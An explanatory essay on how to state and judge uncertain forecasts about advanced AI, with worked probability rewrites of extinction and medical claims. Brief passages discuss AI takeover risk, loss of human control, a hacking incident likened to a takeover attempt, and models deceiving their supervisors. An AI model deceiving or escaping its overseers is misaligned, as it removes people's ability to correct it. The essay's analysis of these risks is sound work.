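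Anthropic had something to sell, since it went public in November, as Zvi mentions in *AI #195*. But Serazio gives no evidence that the warnings attracted investors. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, so the companies do not seem to think that fear attracts customers. Investors might respond differently, but they might also worry about a company whose own staff say its product could kill everyone and perhaps ought to be banned.

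Marketing motives also do not easily explain where the belief came from. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky was publishing papers about extinction by superintelligent AI by 2008, long before anyone could sell shares in Anthropic. This is good evidence that the idea did not begin as an advertisement, but weaker evidence of why a particular executive repeats it now.

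Goedecke finds the danger "too silly to credit" and says he is choosing his intuition over the arguments. This is unusually honest, but a sense of silliness is also a feeling and needs the same scrutiny as fear. People might react the same way to any unprecedented danger.

People can also benefit from using other tones. Talking Points Memo notes that venture capitalists fund groups of founders who promise almost absurd profits, knowing that most will fail, because one might succeed. Founders who compete for that money have a strong reason to sound certain. People who warn of disaster raise money too. The Doom Debates podcast episode *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH + Donation Drive* (Shapira, 2026) combined a discussion of AI systems hacking companies with an appeal for donations.

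Sceptics may have less money at stake but can still have a reputation to protect. A writer known for saying that AI is overrated would find it awkward to say that it has become dangerous. Independent evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that a co-author of its Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR now requires recusal in such cases.

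An incentive to give a warning makes it weaker evidence of what the speaker believes, but doesn't make it evidence that the speaker believes the opposite. Suppose an executive who believes that AI is dangerous has a 90% chance of saying so, and one who doesn't believe it has a 10% chance. The warning is then nine times as likely to come from the believer as from the unbeliever. If fear is good for business and the unbeliever's chance rises to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5. The public then learns very little from the warning about what the executive believes, but still has no reason to infer from it that the executive is lying. Statements that cost the speaker money deserve more weight, which is why people cared that Coxon had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

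### When experts soften their words

Coxon's claim that senior people tone down their fears for the press rests on the word of one former employee. Marks's statement that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more concerned is consistent with that claim, but does not confirm that they hide their concern. If Coxon is right, their calm statements are weak evidence that they feel calm, and even weaker evidence that the danger is small.

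Softening can also make the rule "distrust alarm" seem more justified than it is. Suppose careful researchers learn that words like "kill" make readers trust them less and start writing "serious risks" instead, while careless people keep using alarming words. Alarm will then be more common in bad analyses, and readers will feel that they were right to distrust it, even though the careful researchers changed only their vocabulary.

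Fear of looking foolish may also discourage warnings. In *AI #194*, Zvi claims that some critics are already preparing to call forecasters discredited if 2027 turns out to be ordinary, partly to scare others out of giving warnings. He offers no evidence of that motive in the passage. Still, a researcher who privately gives disaster a 20% chance sees an 80% chance of facing such ridicule, and so has a reason to stay silent or soften the warning.

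People can also underestimate AI without softening anything. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. Both had thought hard about the subject, but if METR is right, their forecasts were too low.

### Do track records help?

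A forecaster's record seems a better guide than tone to whether an analysis is sound, but someone has to choose what to grade. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. When their early predictions were graded, progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. By November 2026, the team thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam, using real tasks, thinks the scenario overestimated the length of tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. All three assessments could be accurate, because they measure different things at different times.

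The team's reputation also rests partly on an earlier forecast that turned out well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that luck contributed to that success and that the team is unlikely to be as lucky again. This caution is sensible because when many people make predictions, a few will do well by chance, and readers will hear more about them than about the others.

A forecaster's opponents are not ideal judges of his predictions either. The *Doom Debates* episode promises to "demolish" predictions that Marcus made in 2022. Some of those may have been wrong, but a fair assessment would grade all his predictions from that year and apply the same rules to the worried forecasters.

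People can also easily judge a forecast too harshly when the event doesn't happen. Zvi compares people who warn about 2027 to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure that Hillary Clinton would win. Silver's final forecast gave Clinton about a 71% chance. If she had won, that would have been evidence for the others' forecast over his by a factor of only about 1.4 (99/71).

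Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027, and another gives 10%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of 5 (50% to 10%). If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by a factor of 1.8 (90% to 50%). Someone who said it "will" happen should then lose more credibility than the first forecaster, because they left no room for the other outcome.

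Calm forecasters can have poor records too. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is underestimating AI progress. When it scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relationship between how accurate participants were and how worried they were about extinction, so the tournament didn't prove either the worried or the unworried right.

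Even a strong relationship would have said little about extinction, because most short-term questions test only one part of that forecast. We can separate the parts:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(loss of control | superintelligence) × P(extinction | loss of control)

Suppose two forecasters both give superintelligence an 80% chance by 2040. The first gives loss of control a 50% chance if superintelligence arrives, and extinction a 50% chance if control is lost. Leaving out extinction by less capable AI, their estimate of extinction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. The second gives 2% to loss of control and 10% to extinction if it happens, which makes 0.16%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 125, yet they could make identical predictions about every benchmark until superintelligence arrives and receive identical scores.

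Christiano's own record has the same limitation. He told Patel that he was happy with many of his past predictions but had been wrong about how fast AI would progress. That suggests his old timelines were too long, but it doesn't show whether his estimate of a roughly 50% chance of AI takeover is too high.

Evidence about the second step would have to come from how AI systems behave when people try to control them. Christiano and Wiblin treat the attack on Hugging Face as such evidence because it unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. They say it mainly lacked agents that saw people as obstacles or aimed to take over completely. Zvi suspects that many people doubt such an incident could become irreversible. He lists some ways it might stop, such as the AI getting its reward and no longer seeking more control, or people noticing in time.

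## How should an uncertain forecast about advanced AI be written?

Readers can argue about the separate parts of a forecast only if the forecaster writes them down. A forecaster should do eight things, in this order:

1. Define the outcome.
2. Set a deadline.
3. State the conditions, such as current policy continuing.
4. Give a central estimate and a range.
5. Say whether the estimate rests on data, a model, an argument or personal judgement.
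6. Name the strongest contrary view.
7. Say what observation would change the estimate, and by how much.
8. State feelings and recommendations separately.

### Outcome, deadline and conditions

Hubinger's forecast was about a clear outcome, the death of all humans, but many forecasts are less clear. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares two prediction-market questions, one about an AI disaster that kills 100,000 people and one about a disaster that kills a million people or does $100 billion of damage. Traders thought the second question more likely to resolve "yes", probably because it also counted financial losses and deliberate misuse of AI. Even professionals can misstate the outcome a forecast refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction, but his figure was for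 things going "really, really badly".

A forecast should give its deadline as a calendar date. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which ends in September 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put readers' chance of dying before the next World Cup, in 2030, at more than 10%. That deadline is six years too early. The newspaper seems to have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's "end of the decade".

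A forecast is more informative when it gives probabilities for two deadlines instead of one. In September, according to Inc. Russia, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A steady 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³ = 0.115), so his figures imply that he expects the annual risk to rise after the first year.

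Conditions can change an estimate as much as definitions can. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports that, under business as usual, the MIT panel of 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk it considered more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that only five risks stayed above 10% when the experts assumed cost-effective safety measures.

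Stating which policy a forecast assumes is especially useful because forecasters find policy hard to predict. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records of forecasting AI's technical progress have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. Someone who understands the technology can give one estimate for current policy and another for a pause, without guessing which governments will choose.

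### The number and the reasons for it

Scott Alexander gave a forecast with most of these parts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, after somebody had misinterpreted his views. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Those three dates are hard to mistake for a single predicted year, which is how many readers took the title of *AI 2027*. He also explained that he could be wrong in either direction, because AI that improves itself could bring the date forward and a shortage of computing power could delay it.

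Forecasters should tell policymakers when an estimate is only a judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that they hoped policymakers would recognise that such figures are "not the result of a validated model or method".

The contrary view in a forecast should be one that a real opponent holds. For an estimate of extinction risk, it could be that of the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She thinks estimates of the danger vary so much "because we are clueless". A weaker view, such as the claim that machines can never do anything unexpected, would make the forecast look stronger than it is.

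A forecaster who says in advance which results would matter has less room to explain away an unwelcome one. Explaining a change of mind afterwards is also helpful, and forecasters often do only that. In April, for example, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. It listed its reasons, which included METR's revised test and results from newly evaluated models.

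A forecast should put feelings and recommendations in separate sentences from the probability estimate, because readers can accept the estimate and reject the rest. Two people who both estimate 10% may disagree about whether to pause AI development, and one may be terrified while the other is not.

### Rewriting "more than 10% within the next decade"

We can split Hubinger's claim into four steps. The percentages below are illustrative and are not his. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier steps have happened.

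| Step | Lower | Central | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence by the end of 2036 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| It pursues goals that endanger humanity | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| People fail to stop it | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Everyone dies by the end of 2036 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| All four | 5% | 10.8% | 20.6% |

Multiplying the central estimates for the four steps, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, gives 10.8%. Lowering every estimate by ten percentage points gives 5%, and raising every one by ten gives about 21%. With 20-point changes, the results are 1.9% and 35.8%. Changing only one estimate has a smaller effect. Lowering the last to 50%, for example, gives 9%. Few people could defend 60% against 50% for any of these steps, so the product is far less certain than the decimal place in 10.8% suggests.

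The most common mistake with this method is to forget that the steps are conditional. Someone may give "people fail to stop it" a low probability because people can easily switch off today's models, but that step concerns a superintelligence that already has dangerous goals.

Adding more steps can also make the final probability artificially low. Eight steps at 80% each give only 17%, and people may hesitate to write 98% even for a step that is almost sure to follow. Forecasters can check for this by also estimating the whole outcome directly. If that gives 30% and the steps give 10%, they should find out why before publishing either.

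A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a route that doesn't require a superintelligence to escape human control, in which harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power make each other worse until they cause a catastrophe. The four steps above therefore support a forecast about superintelligence only, and a forecast about AI in general would need to add the other routes.

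With those limits, a forecaster who accepted the central figures could write:

> I estimate an 11% chance that a superintelligent AI kills every human by the end of 2036 if governments restrict AI no more than they do now. Modest changes to my assumptions give anything from 5% to 21%. This is my own judgement, based on a four-step argument and on tests of current models. The best objection is that nobody has a reliable method for making such estimates. I give a 25% chance that independent tests will show by the end of 2028 that leading models often deceive the people supervising them. I would then raise my estimate to 17%, and otherwise lower it to 9%. Separately, I find this frightening, and I think governments should pause the development of more capable models.

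A bad test result would raise the probability of the second step from 50% to 80%, and a good one would lower it to 40%, which gives the overall figures of 17% and 9%. Weighted by the 25% chance of a bad result and the 75% chance of a good one, these average to the original 11% (0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 9% = 11%).

Hubinger gave no condition or upper limit in his post, so a journalist reporting on it can't supply them. The journalist can accurately report that Hubinger personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036, and that he thinks the risk from present models is low.

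### Rewriting a medical promise

The claim that "AI will bring a century of medical progress in a decade" needs the same treatment. It resembles Amodei's guess about biology but omits his conditions. The outcome is the hardest part to specify, because nobody measures medical progress in years. A forecaster has to choose something that people do measure, such as a halving of the age-adjusted American cancer death rate between 2026 and the end of 2040.

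Suppose AI has an 80% chance of matching the best biologists at planning research by 2030. If it does, suppose it has a 50% chance of finding treatments good enough to halve the death rate, those treatments have a 60% chance of passing trials by 2037, and they then have a 70% chance of reaching enough patients by 2040. These numbers are also illustrative. The probability of the whole promise is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 16.8%

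Lowering the probability of each step by ten percentage points reduces the probability of the whole chain to 8.4%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 30.2%. Someone who hears only about the brilliant AI biologist might expect the promise to come true because the first step is likely, but half of the steps involve trials and hospitals.

Forecasters may also be more reliable about that first step than about the rest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to take the leaders' forecasts of AI capabilities seriously, but it isn't evidence of how quickly regulators will approve a drug or patients will take it.

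An AI forecasting system from FutureSearch produced a similar chain when Alexander tried it for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked whether a new philanthropic project would halve American respiratory infections by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, trials and approval would leave little time, and people may not bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness.

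It also noted that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so they could halve without anyone being able to prove it. Part of the doubt behind the 7% is about measurement rather than medicine. A forecaster should choose an outcome that somebody already records, which is one reason to prefer cancer deaths. The 7% also rests on the assumption that AI won't transform medical research, so it can't be used to refute someone who predicts that AI will.

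A forecaster could rewrite the promise to say that AI has about a 17% chance of halving the American cancer death rate by the end of 2040 under current approval rules, with a range of 8% to 30%. A one-in-six chance of such a large benefit would still be very valuable, though it may sound disappointing after "a century in a decade". Since this forecast doesn't count a smaller fall as a success, the forecaster might add a separate estimate of the chance that the rate falls by a quarter.

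### Forecasting smaller harms

People can score forecasts of disasters less severe than extinction, though not forecasts of extinction itself. Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague experts accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Tetlock is now part of the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a project that applies this approach to harm from AI.

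The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched in September 2026, collects forecasts every week from four leading AI models, each from a different model family. The models give probabilities for disasters of many sizes, over periods from six months to the end of the century. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short reason with its answers. The headline figure is the median of the four.

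These were the models' estimates on 10 September for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, beside those of the institute's human expert panel from the spring:

| Deadline | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
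| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Both groups disagree with Hubinger, and the different definitions can't explain the disagreement. Extinction by 2036 would also count as AIRO's 2050 outcome, so Hubinger's probability for that outcome must be more than 10%, while the models' estimate is 6%.

On 23 September, Harford reported the 2050 figure as less than 5%. The models make new forecasts every week, so anyone who quotes AIRO should give the date.

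The smaller harms are the most useful for checking the forecasts. AIRO also covers epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions, at several levels of severity, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. If such events happen much more or less often than the models predict, people will know within years whether the models underestimate or overestimate the risk.

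That knowledge may not apply to extinction. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* found that harm so far has been only weakly related to how capable the AI was, and that simple, single-purpose systems have caused many of the incidents. A count of those incidents is weak evidence about a superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity would not survive the first real failure, there might be few medium-sized disasters to learn from.

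The forecasters' own record has a similar gap. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test, ForecastBench, in July 2026. But Epoch AI explains that its questions come from prediction markets and databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, not from unprecedented catastrophes.

Agreement among the models is also weak evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models may agree because they were trained on much the same text, including published estimates. If so, estimates from four models are much weaker evidence than estimates from four independent experts.

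### Conditional forecasts and early indicators

An early indicator is something people can observe soon that should change their estimate of a later danger. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for finding such indicators. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and helped them draw simplified networks linking each event to the events it would make more or less likely. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

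*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* provides a good example of a conditional forecast. The median estimate among 46 biology and biosecurity experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Anyone can give a model that test, so governments can learn that the danger has grown before an epidemic starts.

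AIRO's models also make conditional forecasts. They forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 176 by March 2027. Each model's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was higher if that score was at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast. The combined increase was a factor of 1.42, which would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

There are two reasons for caution about such figures. In an earlier test, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A conditional forecast also doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. For example, someone who believes that pausing AI development reduces the danger might still give catastrophe a higher probability if governments pause than if they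 don't, because governments would probably pause only after a terrifying accident. A forecaster who recommends a policy should estimate its effect with everything else as it is now.

Indicators may also resolve less disagreement than people hope. In the Rosenberg study, answering one of the best questions would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between sceptical and concerned participants.

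### Sets of scenarios

Scenarios help when the main uncertainty is what kind of future to expect. Harford recounts a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a company that made mainframes. Its planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not asked what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand exactly and still not have foreseen laptops and game consoles.

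The OECD and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both use several contrasting scenarios instead of a single story. In the report's scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. A government can check a policy against all four. A law that works only if progress continues at its present pace would fail in the other three, while funding to detect new epidemics would be useful in all of them. Readers are also less likely to mistake a set of scenarios for a prophecy than they are a single vivid story about a specific year.

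But those four scenarios differ only in the speed of progress, which is close to the mainframe company's mistake. They don't distinguish a world in which three companies control the best AI from one in which anybody can download it, although the dangers would be very different. A better set would vary at least two things, such as the speed of progress and who controls the AI.

If a forecast lists scenarios without probabilities, readers have to guess how likely each one is. Writers can prevent this by giving each scenario a rough probability, provided the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every case.

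### What experiments support

Experiments support the first four steps better than the last four. AI Impacts got different answers when it randomly varied the wording of its questions, so the definition of an outcome matters. Readers of climate reports understood likelihood words better with numbers beside them, and numerical ranges reduced trust in official statistics only slightly. None of those experiments showed readers a forecast about AI. The reason for a deadline is logical, since without one a forecaster can always say the event is still to come.

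The case for the other steps rests on argument. Readers plausibly judge a forecast better when they know its basis, its best critic and what would change it. But they may skip all three, or dismiss the forecast because it names a critic. An experiment could give readers the long and short versions of the same estimate and ask what probability, outcome and deadline they remember.

### A version short enough to quote

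People may ignore a careful statement. Hubinger's two sentences spread around the world within days, but nobody would have put the long rewrite above in a headline. A forecaster who believes the danger is urgent might accept some misunderstanding to reach a much larger audience.

The trade is less severe than it looks, because most of the essentials fit in one sentence:

> I estimate that, under current policy, superintelligent AI has about an 11% chance (5–21%) of killing everyone by the end of 2036.

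That is 24 words, and Hubinger used 20. It is no gentler than his post, because it still includes "killing everyone". The full basis, the contrary view and the indicators can go on a linked page. The medical promise can be just as short: "I think AI has about a 17% chance (8–30%) of halving America's cancer death rate by the end of 2040 under current approval rules."

Editors may shorten even a brief forecast. The Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) includes a number, a deadline and a source, but "risk to humanity" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, and naming the outcome would have taken no more space.

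A writer who can't include both the range and the condition should drop the range. Readers can still see from the word "about" that the number is approximate, but they couldn't tell from "an 11% chance of killing everyone by 2036" that the estimate assumes governments do nothing new.
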